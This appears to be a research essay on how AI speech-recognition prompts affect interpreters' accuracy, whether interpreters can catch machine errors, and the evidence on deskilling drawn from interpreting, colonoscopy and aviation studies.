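Researchers who score only the numbers won't detect the missed sentence, and scoring the whole performance combines all three outcomes into one average. Researchers have mostly reported averages, which are better evidence of whether prompts help than of whether interpreters catch errors in them. Most also used recorded speeches and simultaneous interpreting, so their results apply more directly to conferences than to clinics.

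### How prompts help and get in the way

The interpreting scholar Daniel Gile describes simultaneous interpreting as listening, remembering, speaking and coordinating the three, all with the same limited mental capacity. According to his "tightrope hypothesis", interpreters work close to that limit most of the time, so a small extra demand can cause a mistake.

An on-screen prompt reduces how much an interpreter has to remember. She can often reconstruct a forgotten phrase from context, but not a figure such as 4,372, so without a prompt she has to hold it in mind while she finishes the previous sentence. With a prompt, she can read the figure when she needs it. But reading also takes mental capacity, and she has to do it while the speaker is still talking.

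*The interpreter as developer* (2026) is an account by an interpreter who built his own prompting tool with the help of a language model. He once could not tell by ear whether a speaker had said "proton" or "photon". Without the tool he would have guessed from what he knew of physics, but he settled it by glancing at the screen. He calls this "certainty on demand where certainty is scarce". When a sentence had difficult grammar, he let himself fall further behind the speaker and worked on the beginning, since the rest stayed on the screen.

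These are one man's recollections, not measurements. The word on the screen was also a guess, because the recogniser had only the same sound to work from and output the more likely word. Its guesses may well be more accurate than a tired interpreter's, but she can't tell which ones are uncertain unless the tool shows confidence scores.

Prompts also arrive late, since the software has to process a word, and sometimes the next few, before it can settle on a transcript. Fantinuoli and Montecchio (2022), in *Defining maximum acceptable latency of AI-enhanced CAI tools*, found that interpreters could cope with a delay of three seconds without any major loss of accuracy or fluency. At 140 words a minute, the speaker says seven more words in that time. An interpreter who normally follows two seconds behind must either wait for a number to appear or say it first. If she correctly says "fifteen"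 and the screen then shows "50", she has a second or two to decide whether to change her answer.

### The benefit for students

In recordings of real interpreting, interpreters get wrong or leave out nearly one number in five, so early research concentrated on numbers. In *Automatic speech recognition in the booth*, Defrancq and Fantinuoli gave student interpreters, all first-time users, a running transcript with the numbers highlighted. The system's precision was 96%. The students interpreted numbers most accurately when they appeared to look at the transcript, and less accurately when they had it but did not seem to use it, or had none. The researchers judged this from video, so they could not be sure what the students had read. The students may also have looked more often when they had attention to spare, which would make the transcript seem more useful than it was.

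Later experiments with students had similar results. Yuan and Wang tracked the eye movements of 13 trainees interpreting on Zoom with and without live captions. The trainees turned to the captions for numbers and names, and got more of them right with captions. Wang, Wang and Yuan, in *The function of ASR-generated live transcription in simultaneous interpreting*, also report fewer errors on terms, numbers and names with a transcript. However, their trainees always worked without a transcript in the first half of the task and with one in the second. By then they were used to the speaker, which may explain part of the improvement.

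*From sight to insight* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 student interpreters working between Chinese and English relied extensively on the live transcript. In a comparison of four ways of working, trainees did better with live captions than with no text, but worse than with the speaker's script.

The benefit of captions probably depends on how hard the speech is. Twelve native Chinese-speaking postgraduate students interpreted English talks at two speeds. At about 157 words a minute, captions raised their accuracy by about eight points. At about 113 words a minute, their average accuracy was 73.1 with captions and 75.6 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who can keep up with a speaker by ear seem to gain little from reading the same words.

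### The benefit for professionals

There is less evidence on working interpreters. In an experiment by Li and Chmiel, 23 professionals interpreted into their native language without captions and with simulated captions at four levels of precision, from 80% to 100%. They looked at the captions more than at the speaker. *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting* (Su and Li, 2025) reports that captions at every level made the interpreters more accurate on names, numbers and key words.

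The results on mental effort are less convincing. Brain recordings showed a lower load with the 100% and 80% captions, but apparently not with the 95% and 90% captions. If better captions reduced effort, the 95% captions should have lowered it more than the 80% ones. The interpreters reported no reduction in effort.

In their own experiment, Su and Li gave 14 professional interpreters, who averaged seven years' experience, both a live transcript and a live machine translation. Each interpreted one speech from Chinese into English and another from English into Chinese. The table shows how much of their viewing time they spent on each text. They spent most of the rest looking at the speaker's slides or other parts of the screen.

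| Direction | Transcript of the speaker | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese into English | 46% | 9% |
| English into Chinese | 31% | 22% |

The interpreters paid more attention to both the transcript and the translation when these were in Chinese, their first language. One interpreter said that with very little time, "I will choose to read the Chinese text first." When they worked into Chinese, those who looked longer at the Chinese translation tended to interpret more accurately. Time spent on the transcript did not predict accuracy in either direction.

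This does not show that reading the translation made anyone more accurate, since better interpreters may have had more time to read. Everyone had both texts, so there was no comparison with unaided work. The conditions were also easy. The speakers talked at about 100 words a minute, the slides repeated the main points, and the interpreters averaged more than 7 out of 8 for accuracy. Both texts scored 98%, which left few machine errors to catch.

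Robert, de Boe and Saxena found that looking at a transcript had a positive but limited effect on interpreting performance, with great variability between participants. A tool that helps interpreters on average could therefore hinder some of them.

### When the prompt is wrong

Some wrong prompts are easier to reject than others. One system in Ding's study transcribed Dario Amodei's "engineering leads" as "engineering leaks". An interpreter would probably ignore that prompt, because Amodei's next words were about engineers who no longer write code. Another system transcribed Rishi Sunak's "raw computing power" as "real computing power", which makes sense in the speech, so an interpreter who had not heard the word clearly might well use it.

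Numbers and names in prompts are hard to check from context. For example, "fifty milligrams" usually fits as well as "fifteen milligrams". Prompts are therefore most useful for the words that interpreters are least able to check, except by listening to the speaker.

Li and Chmiel's experiment offers the best clue to how professionals cope with wrong captions, because the captions contained errors at known rates. Professionals' accuracy improved even when the captions had 80% precision. If they had repeated everything they read, about a fifth of those words should have been wrong, which is close to the usual error rate for numbers. The improvement suggests that they rejected some of the errors but doesn't prove it, because they may have made more mistakes than that without captions, or the caption errors may have fallen mostly on words that nobody scored. Li and Chmiel suggest that precision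 of 90% or higher is best, although one word in ten is still wrong at 90%.

Accuracy varies with the language. Chmiel (2025), in *Sztuczna inteligencja w kabinie* ("Artificial intelligence in the booth"), cites averages of 98.6% for English and 96.3% for less common languages. At 140 words a minute, that means about two wrong words a minute in English and five in the other languages. Accuracy can also drop below these averages. Four current tools, including Zoom's captions and the interpreting program InterpretBank, all became less accurate on numbers and specialised terms as the speech became more difficult.

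Signs that interpreters repeat errors from the prompts come mainly from consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter talks after the speaker has stopped. In one such test, speech recognition made the interpreting more faithful to the original but also slower, with more silent pauses. When the speaker had an unfamiliar accent, interpreters could rely on the transcript too much, and the quality of their language suffered. An unfamiliar accent makes the speaker harder to understand and may also cause recognition errors, so interpreters may depend on the transcript when it is least reliable.

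Riccardi (2024), in *Changes in the Interpreting Landscape*, describes an experiment by Michele Restuccia with Sight-Terp, a tool for consecutive interpreting. Some interpreters kept the transcript as a backup to their handwritten notes, while others translated directly from it. Working from notes gives much better protection against transcript errors, because an interpreter who has written "15" will see that the transcript shows a different number. Without notes, she can check the transcript only against her memory.

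Interpreters can also lose content while they check the screen. The twelve postgraduates were silent for 40% of the time they spent looking at captions, although silence doesn't always mean lost content, since interpreters also pause to listen. In addition, 37.5% of participants said they could not hear properly while concentrating on the captions. This presumably means three out of eight who answered, since 37.5% of twelve is not a whole number. One student missed whole sentences, and nearly all the participants complained about the delay.

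These were students, and experience may make it easier to divide attention. But two professional interpreters who tried Su and Li's display before the experiment said the translation's changing wording occasionally distracted them.

### What to put on the screen

A narrow display shows only what the interpreter is likely to need. The University of Mainz's *Artificial Boothmate for Numbers*, a demonstration tool, shows only numbers. InterpretBank can also pick out specialised terms and names. Chmiel points out that the interpreter can then look at one part of the screen instead of searching a whole transcript. But a number on its own lacks context. If the screen shows "50" and the speaker has mentioned a dose, an age and a percentage, the interpreter has to remember which one it belongs to. A full transcript gives the context but takes longer to read. Interpreters may not agree on which display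 is better. When interpreting students were asked whether they would find a full transcript useful, exactly half said yes.

A transcript in the speaker's language is probably better than a translation for catching errors, because the interpreter can compare the words on the screen directly with what she has just heard. A translation may contain both recognition errors and translation errors, and she cannot always tell them apart. An interpreter who saw Amodei's "march" in English would have had no trouble with it, but one reading the Chinese translation, which rendered it as the month, would have had to notice the mistake and think of a better word while listening to the next sentence.

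However, Su and Li's results give some reason to keep showing the translation to interpreters working into their first language, since those who looked at it more were more accurate. Translations of specialised terms are safer to show than translations of whole sentences. InterpretBank takes them from a glossary that the interpreter prepared before the event, so she has already approved the wording. The tool can still misidentify the term that was spoken, but it can't invent a translation.

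Another problem is that the text keeps changing. Tencent's system, which Su and Li used, displays words quickly and then revises some of them after processing more speech. It made about 5.8 changes to the transcript for every 100 words, or roughly six a minute at the speed of those speeches. The translation was even less stable, because Chinese and English order the parts of a sentence differently. A designer could hold text back until it is stable, but this would add to the delay. For numbers, it may be better to show the first guess immediately in grey and turn it black when the recogniser stops revising it, so that the interpreter knows which numbers to treat with caution. Nobody seems to have tested this with interpreters.

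Chmiel also describes a much broader use of AI, in which the interpreter reads out a live machine translation and edits it while listening to the speaker. Chmiel leaves open whether this works better than prompts for difficult items. With number prompts, the interpreter produces the sentence and the machine supplies a detail, but with this method everything the machine writes reaches the audience unless the interpreter changes it.

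### The case for prompts and the case against

Intercall, which shows running text in both languages, is a current example of a broad display. Antonyan reports that interpreters who rely on it consistently praise it. That may be true, but this group excludes any interpreters who tried the product and found it distracting. The company's own user count shows demand, but it doesn't measure how often those users repeat a wrong number, and a promotional profile is unlikely to report that.

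Still, interpreters have good reason to want such tools. Ding suggests that a live transcript could help because interpreters tend to drop items from lists under pressure. She is publishing the effect of the transcripts in her own study separately. On each passage of prepared speech, the best system was still more accurate than at least 9 of the 13 interpreters who had a transcript. On the interview passages, where context mattered more, it outperformed at most 5 of 13.

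The builder of the homemade tool also argues that prompts free his attention for interpreting. He calls the tool a "safety net" because it checks for missed terms so that he doesn't have to.

The best argument against relying on interpreters to catch the tool's mistakes is that an interpreter who has stopped watching for missed terms is less likely to notice when the tool misses one too. A missing prompt is harder to spot than a wrong one because there is nothing on the screen to check against the speech. An interpreter who expects every number to appear may listen less closely to numbers, and then be unable to supply one when the tool omits it. Besides the errors that reading prompts causes during an assignment, interpreters worry about what constant reading may do to their skills over the years.

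### Is an interpreter with prompts a safeguard?

Prompts can make an interpreter more accurate even if she never catches a machine error. Suppose that she gets 20% of numbers wrong or leaves them out when she works alone, and that 96% of her prompts are right. Suppose also that she always uses the right ones. When she rejects a wrong prompt, she relies on her own hearing and is wrong 20% of the time as before. Her chance of getting a number wrong is then

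(1 − a) × (r + (1 − r) × u)

where a is the share of prompts that are right, r is the chance that she repeats a wrong one, and u is her error rate without prompts. The table applies this to 1,000 numbers, of which the machine gets 40 wrong.

| What she does with wrong prompts | Numbers wrong or missing, of 1,000 | Machine errors she corrects, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Works without prompts | 200 | None to correct |
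| Repeats all of them | 40 | 0 |
| Repeats half of them | 24 | 16 |
| Rejects all of them | 8 | 32 |

An interpreter who copies every prompt cuts her errors on numbers from 200 to 40 but corrects none of the software's errors. She would have got 32 of those 40 numbers right without the prompts. An experiment that measured only her accuracy would record a large improvement, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that she is a reliable check on the software.

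The prompts also change the kind of error she makes. Without them, many of her 200 errors would be omissions or rough figures, such as "several thousand". The 40 that remain when she copies the prompts are all exact but false numbers. If a false number does five times as much harm as a missing one, the ratio Ding used for major and minor errors, 40 false numbers do as much harm as 200 missing ones. But some of the 200 would also be false, so the prompts would probably still reduce the total harm.

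The audience can also lose a warning if an interpreter reads a wrong number from a screen and sounds as sure as the machine would. Chmiel observes that interpreters who are struggling often hesitate, which listeners can take as a sign to be careful.

The figures in the table are only an example, calculated as if the interpreter hears the numbers the machine got wrong as well as any others. This is optimistic, because a cough or strong accent that caused the machine's error may have affected her too. If she misheard 60% of those numbers, 24 of the 40 would still be wrong or missing, instead of 8, even if she rejected every wrong prompt. The table also leaves out anything she misses while checking.

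An interpreter with prompts is a much better safeguard than a nurse who knows only one of the languages. The interpreter can immediately reject a mistranslation like the month of March, and she doesn't depend on the screen for most of what she says. She is least likely to catch an error in an isolated number, name or term that sounds plausible, and most prompts are for these items. To measure how often she misses such errors, researchers would have to record, for each wrong or missing prompt, what the interpreter said and whether she interpreted the next sentence correctly.

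An interpreter in a clinic who hears "fifteen" but sees "fifty" on the screen can ask the doctor which is right, which is rarely possible from a conference booth. A hospital that gives its interpreters AI prompts could require them to ask whenever the prompt shows a different dose from the one they heard. The question would take a few seconds.

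## Whether interpreters are losing skill

Knowing when to stop and ask whether the doctor said fifteen or fifty is a skill that interpreters build over years of work without a screen. Any oversight that relies on qualified interpreters assumes that they will still be available, and still be good, after machines have interpreted most routine conversations for a decade. Many interpreters worry about deskilling, but nobody appears to have measured it in interpreting. People also use the word for changes in which no interpreter has lost a skill.

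### Deskilling and what people mistake for it

To demonstrate deskilling, researchers would have to test the same interpreters without any tools, before and after a machine took over part of their work. They would also need a comparison group whose work had stayed the same, because scores can change for other reasons, such as age or a harder test. The effect of the machine is then

(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

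where A₁ and A₂ are the average scores, before and after, of the interpreters who lost work to the machine, and B₁ and B₂ are those of the comparison group. If A falls from 82 to 76 while B falls from 81 to 79, the machine accounts for 4 of the 6 points lost.

The table compares deskilling with four other changes that can look like it.

| Change | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | An interpreter who used to handle emergency calls well can't keep up with one after a machine has taken most of her calls for two years | Repeated tests of the same people without tools, with a comparison group |
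| Beginners never acquire the skill | A student who always trains with live captions never learns to hold numbers in memory | Tests of new graduates without tools, compared with earlier graduates at the same stage |
| Fewer jobs | A hospital halves its interpreting staff, and those who stay are as good as before | Posts, hours and income |
| Narrower work with less discretion | An interpreter who used to manage whole consultations now only confirms the doses that software sends her | A log of her tasks and of the decisions she may make herself |
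| Worse performance while a tool is present | An interpreter misses a sentence because she is reading a caption | The same person's scores with and without the tool, in the same week |

Sociologists often use "deskilling" to mean the narrowing of a job. They follow Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that managers broke skilled jobs into simple tasks to make workers cheaper and easier to control. An interpreter's job can be narrowed in this way without the interpreter losing any ability, at least at first.

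Several of these changes can happen at once, and an average score will not separate them. Suppose an agency's 100 interpreters average 80 on a test taken without tools. If 30 interpreters who also average 80 retire and newcomers who average 60 replace them, the agency's average falls to 74, although nobody has got worse.

How long a drop in performance lasts also matters. An interpreter who struggles on her first day without captions but recovers within a week had grown used to the tool and has hardly lost any skill, though a patient who needs her on that first day is still affected.

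### From lost assignments to weaker oversight

The classic statement of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the machine and do the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had the least practice.

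Applied to interpreting, the argument has five steps:

1. Machines take over routine interpreting.
2. Interpreters build and maintain their skill largely through routine interpreting.
3. The work that remains does not replace this practice.
4. Interpreters' unaided skill therefore falls.
5. Overseeing the machine depends on that skill, so oversight gets worse too.

Machines are clearly taking some routine work, but perhaps less than their sales suggest. In The Brussels Times' *I wouldn't recommend anyone in their 20s study interpreting*, the interpreting researcher Bart Defrancq cites vendors' usage reports, which say that machine interpreting has not shrunk the market for human interpreters because most of its buyers did not use interpreting before. Vendors have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and their records can't show how many interpreters a client would otherwise have hired.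 But it fits what *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Interpreting* (Petrocheilou, 2026) describes at the World Health Organization (WHO). Departments with little money asked whether they could use AI at meetings, and in 2025 the WHO's interpreters tested Wordly, an AI interpreting product, on speeches in six languages. Only 1 of 90 interpretations passed. The WHO now allows AI only at internal staff meetings, and only if someone present understands the languages. Such meetings are probably among the easier assignments for an interpreter, but a department without a budget may never have hired one.

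Routine work plausibly maintains skill, though the effect is easy to overstate. An interpreter who confirms her thousandth appointment probably learns nothing new, but she does practice understanding accents, switching languages and recalling ordinary words quickly, all of which she also needs in an emergency. Easy assignments matter more for beginners, because a hospital can't responsibly send them to interpret a cancer diagnosis in their first week. If machines take over the easy assignments, beginners may have no safe work to start with.

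The third step is the most open to challenge. If machines handle questions about parking and leave diagnoses to interpreters, interpreters will spend a larger share of their time on difficult conversations. This may sharpen their skills, depending on how employers divide the remaining work. Suppose 100 interpreters each work 20 hours a week, and a machine takes the 70% of those hours that are routine, leaving 600 hours of difficult work. The employer could keep 30 interpreters at 20 hours each. They would get over three times as much difficult practice as before, and might well improve if the strain of interpreting nothing but bad news didn't make them quit. Or the employer could keep all 100 on call for 6 hours each. Each would lose 70% of their practice and gain no extra difficult work. Cutting jobs may therefore protect the skill of those who stay, while keeping everyone on fewer hours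 may erode it. However, the smaller group would also struggle to cover nights and rare languages.

Interpreters may keep their skill even if they practise less. They usually still use both languages at home, with friends and when reading, and people can retain skills they have practised for decades. How fast interpreting skill fades has to be measured, and the closest measurements come from other professions.

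The last step assumes that an overseer needs the skills that fade. Some old skills may stop mattering, as mental arithmetic did for most people who own a calculator. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their letter about doctors who use AI, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. This becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

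Losing a skill matters less if the interpreter no longer needs it. If software builds reliable glossaries, an interpreter who gets slower at making them by hand has lost little of value. But she might also let her memory for numbers weaken because they now appear on her screen, and she still needs it to notice that "fifty" is wrong. Oversight jobs also require different skills. A standby interpreter who takes over has to interpret at full speed, so any loss of skill matters immediately. An auditor can replay a recording as often as she likes, so she needs a good knowledge of both languages far more than speed.

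### What is known about interpreters themselves

No longitudinal study appears to have measured interpreters' unaided skill before and after machines took over part of their work. The prompt experiments compared interpreting with and without on-screen text over a few speeches, so they could detect help or distraction but not a gradual loss of skill.

Research on trainees has the same gap. Captions help students with numbers and names while the captions are on screen. To find out how captions affect learning, a school would have to train one group with captions and another without, then test both without captions at the end of the course. None of the student experiments described so far did this.

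Surveys record what interpreters believe, but finding out whether they are losing skill requires testing them. In April 2025 Petrocheilou surveyed 49 conference interpreters in Greece, Cyprus and Italy, more than half of whom had over 31 years' experience. Asked whether AI would replace the profession by 2030, 55% thought it might, 8% were sure it would, and 37% expected no effect. Several blamed AI and computer-assisted tools for a new generation of weaker interpreters. They may be right, but experienced people in many professions think poorly of newcomers, and nobody tested these newcomers. Even if they are right, the newcomers never acquired the skill, so they can't have lost it. Petrocheilou also cites a survey of 496 conference interpreters who were cautiously open to new technology but worried about its effect on traditional skills, which is a reason to test those skills.

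The most striking account is anecdotal. *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (rpstranslations, 27 November 2026) relays colleagues' reports from two events where people hired as conference interpreters read machine translations aloud from their screens. Interpreters in other booths noticed unusually long delays, repeated mistakes with names, and cultural references that made no sense. When colleagues confronted them, the readers reportedly admitted it and boasted that AI made them sound like native speakers of both languages. The blogger also saw an interpreter, hired for consecutive work, translate from a live transcript instead of from memory and notes.

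These are three cases, two of them second-hand, from a writer who often criticises AI interpreting. They can't show how common the practice is, and they are doubtful examples of deskilling. The people at the two events were working from a language they were supposed to understand thoroughly but not necessarily speak like natives. They had no skill to lose if they used the machine because they had never understood the language well enough, but if they could once have worked without it, they might well lose that ability after a few years of reading its output aloud. The account does raise an immediate problem for oversight, because a client who thinks a human is checking the machine may be paying for someone who repeats whatever it produces.

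### Jobs and courses

Figures on employment are easier to find than figures on skill, though most of them also cover written translation. According to ELIA's *Restoring the Balance* (2025), European language companies with revenue below €10 million reported an average decline in 2024. Of the companies surveyed, 77% attributed the downturn to structural changes, especially the adoption of language technology and clients' new buying habits. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* (2025) covered 114 members of a Belgian professional association. Just over a third earned less in 2024 than the year before, while just under a third earned more.

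Petrocheilou cites a 2025 study that ranked occupations by how much their work overlaps with what people do in Microsoft's Copilot. Interpreters and translators came first, with an overlap of 98% of their work activities. Copilot is a chatbot, so the figure is better evidence about written translation than about interpreting a conversation at a bedside. Official American statistics don't separate the two kinds of work either, since they count interpreters and translators as one occupation.

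The evidence on interpreting alone is mostly opinion. Jaciara Topley Lira, a freelance interpreter accredited by the United Nations, told The Brussels Times that the market would become much smaller and that she would not recommend the profession to anyone in their twenties. In *Interpreting without intelligence*, Fantinuoli (2025) expects demand to fall in some parts of the market, fees to come under pressure, and interpreters to be pushed to the margins of technology-driven work. This is a forecast by an experienced observer with past ties to an interpreting company.

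Falling enrolment could give an early warning, because students who don't enrol now won't be on standby rotas in five years. Figures for interpreting courses alone are hard to find. ATC's *Universities hold the key to reversing the UK's language crisis* reports that three British professional bodies have urged universities to protect their language courses, but the pressure is on language courses in general, not just interpreting. Lower enrolment would also reduce the number of interpreters rather than their skill, unless schools lowered their standards to fill places.

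Job losses can still lead to deskilling. CIOL's *The landscape for linguists in 2026* (2026) lists ways freelance linguists are adapting, including specialising in higher-value work and diversifying into editing and marketing. An interpreter who specialises may keep or improve her skill, but one who now spends four days a week editing text gets little practice at interpreting, even though she still works as a linguist.

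### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can draw a box around suspicious tissue as they work. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

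Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change to give doctors time to adjust. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience.

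The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result had surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025).

The researchers did not assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence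 in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had the software. An earlier trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did so here, the unaided rate would be about 21%, close to the 22.4% on AI-free days. The gap between days with and without AI was therefore about the size expected from the earlier trial, but both rates were lower than before the software was introduced. The doctors may have become less careful on all days, or the patients may have changed.

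Two other studies found no decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced | 53, no novices |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When doctors worked unaided | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | Before AI and after its removal | In rooms without AI, over three years |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No clear change | No decline |

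*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The rate for experienced doctors was 28.3% before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Those doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may not have relied on it much. The confidence interval also includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also didn't count the smallest polyps, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly minor adenomas, since they found as many advanced ones as before.

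*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found that doctors in Japan who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those with low rates did not change significantly. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomed the results but noted that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, although that study included none.

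Pedersen and colleagues suggest the findings may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, and it seems the more likely explanation for a change within three months in people with decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as a way to generate hypotheses. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

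### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Pilots have worked with automation for longer than interpreters have. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation for most of each one, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This supports the claim that even people with thousands of hours of experience need regular practice to maintain their skill. But the study compared different pilots at one time instead of following the same pilots over time, and long-haul pilots would get less landing practice even without an autopilot.

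In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

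If interpreting is similar to flying in this respect, a test of vocabulary or fluency could miss the loss that matters most. A standby interpreter who steps in when machine interpreting fails might still speak both languages fluently but be slow to work out what the patient has misunderstood. She has to work out what point the conversation has reached, much as the pilots had to work out where they were.

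### How far the comparisons go

The colonoscopists' situation is closest to that of interpreters who work with live AI prompts. Both do the whole task themselves while software points things out, and both risk getting into the habit of waiting for the cue. The Polish study also suggests that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them were already used to the software and did worse than usual without it. Research on prompts could have the same problem. Interpreters who use captions every day might do worse than usual when an experimenter takes them away, which would make the captions look more helpful than they are.

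Machine interpreting with a human on standby is more like long-haul flying, because the machine does the work and the human gets less practice. It may be worse for skill in one respect, because many interpreters are freelancers who earn by the assignment. When they lose assignments, they also lose practice, and they may eventually leave the profession. The Polish doctors, by contrast, still did almost half their examinations without AI, and pilots draw a salary while the autopilot flies. Airlines also have to make sure that pilots have recently landed an aircraft, real or simulated, while few employers check how recently an interpreter has worked.

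Interpreters may be better protected from skill loss than pilots in one respect, because outside work they have many reasons to speak both languages, while pilots rarely have a reason to fly by hand. Everyday conversation should preserve vocabulary and listening better than it preserves the ability to interpret a consent discussion in both directions without losing a detail.

Loss of skill would be harder to notice in interpreting than in medicine or aviation. Hospitals can calculate detection rates from ordinary records, and simulators measure how far pilots stray off course. Interpreters are not routinely scored, and one who misses a detail may never find out. Interpreters are therefore poorly placed to judge whether they are getting worse, which is another weakness of surveys that ask them.

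Students may face a different risk. The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, they found no clear lasting gain, so the software had improved the doctors' results without clearly improving their own skill. Captions could have the same effect on interpreting students, who might pass their courses with good marks and not realize how much they depended on the captions until the system failed.

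Bainbridge described this difference between generations in 1983. The people then watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and she warned that the plants depended on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. The interpreters who now take over from machines also learned to interpret without them. Even if tests found no decline in these interpreters' skill, the results would be poor evidence about the people who will replace them.

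## How interpreters' skills could be kept

Interpreters who learned the job before AI need a way to keep their skills, and students need a way to develop them. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any remedy with interpreters. Medicine has made little more progress. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish colonoscopy study, as saying, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

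Randomised trials support regular practice, though they studied other kinds of work. One experiment with learners supports giving people feedback on how much they rely on AI. Reserving ordinary calls for humans, testing interpreters without tools and paying them to stand by are still only recommendations. To estimate roughly what each measure would cost, suppose an interpreter earns $40 an hour.

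### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results on skills that involve some physical movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half the accuracy they had gained from training in about six and a half months, and half the speed in 13 months. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or nearly one standard deviation a year. After a year, someone who had been average at the end of training would outperform only about a sixth of the group as it was then.

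A review by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, put the loss of skill after more than a year without practice at 1.4 standard deviations. Skill faded more on mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demand speed, which is a concern for interpreters because their work is mental and must be accurate. But skill held up better on real-world tasks than on artificial ones, and 88% of the data came from laboratories. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite considered practice beyond basic competence the best protection against skill loss, and an interpreter with twenty years' experience has had a great deal of it.

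These rates also describe complete disuse, whereas an interpreter who loses calls to a machine usually keeps some. Skills also fade at different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review, reports that emergency airway skills declined within four to six months, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasted more than a year. It also notes that much of this research involves novices and recent graduates. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had 60% to 76% of their gains after a year. These figures cannot be applied directly to interpreting, but six months away from difficult calls seems long enough to justify a check, especially for a beginner.

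### Practice without AI

Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, taught 38 medical students and doctors with no surgical experience to stitch with keyhole instruments in a training box at home. After two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to keep practising for at least 30 minutes every two weeks and the other half to stop. An expert who didn't know who had practised scored their stitching on a scale where 8 is perfect and anything above 40 is very poor. Both groups scored 20 after the initial training. Six months later, those who had kept practising scored 17 and those who had stopped scored 30.

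Nearly everyone in the group that stopped broke the rules by warming up before the tests, typically with two attempts. They still did much worse, so a standby interpreter who is out of practice probably can't rely on a quick warm-up.

The kind of refresher matters too. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant and tested them two weeks later. Some had a half-hour refresher in between. Refreshers reduced mistakes, most of all when students repeated the procedure instead of taking a test on it or rehearsing it mentally. *What should I do now?* reports that virtual-reality refreshers also helped 24 trainee chemical technicians make fewer errors and respond faster in emergency exercises.

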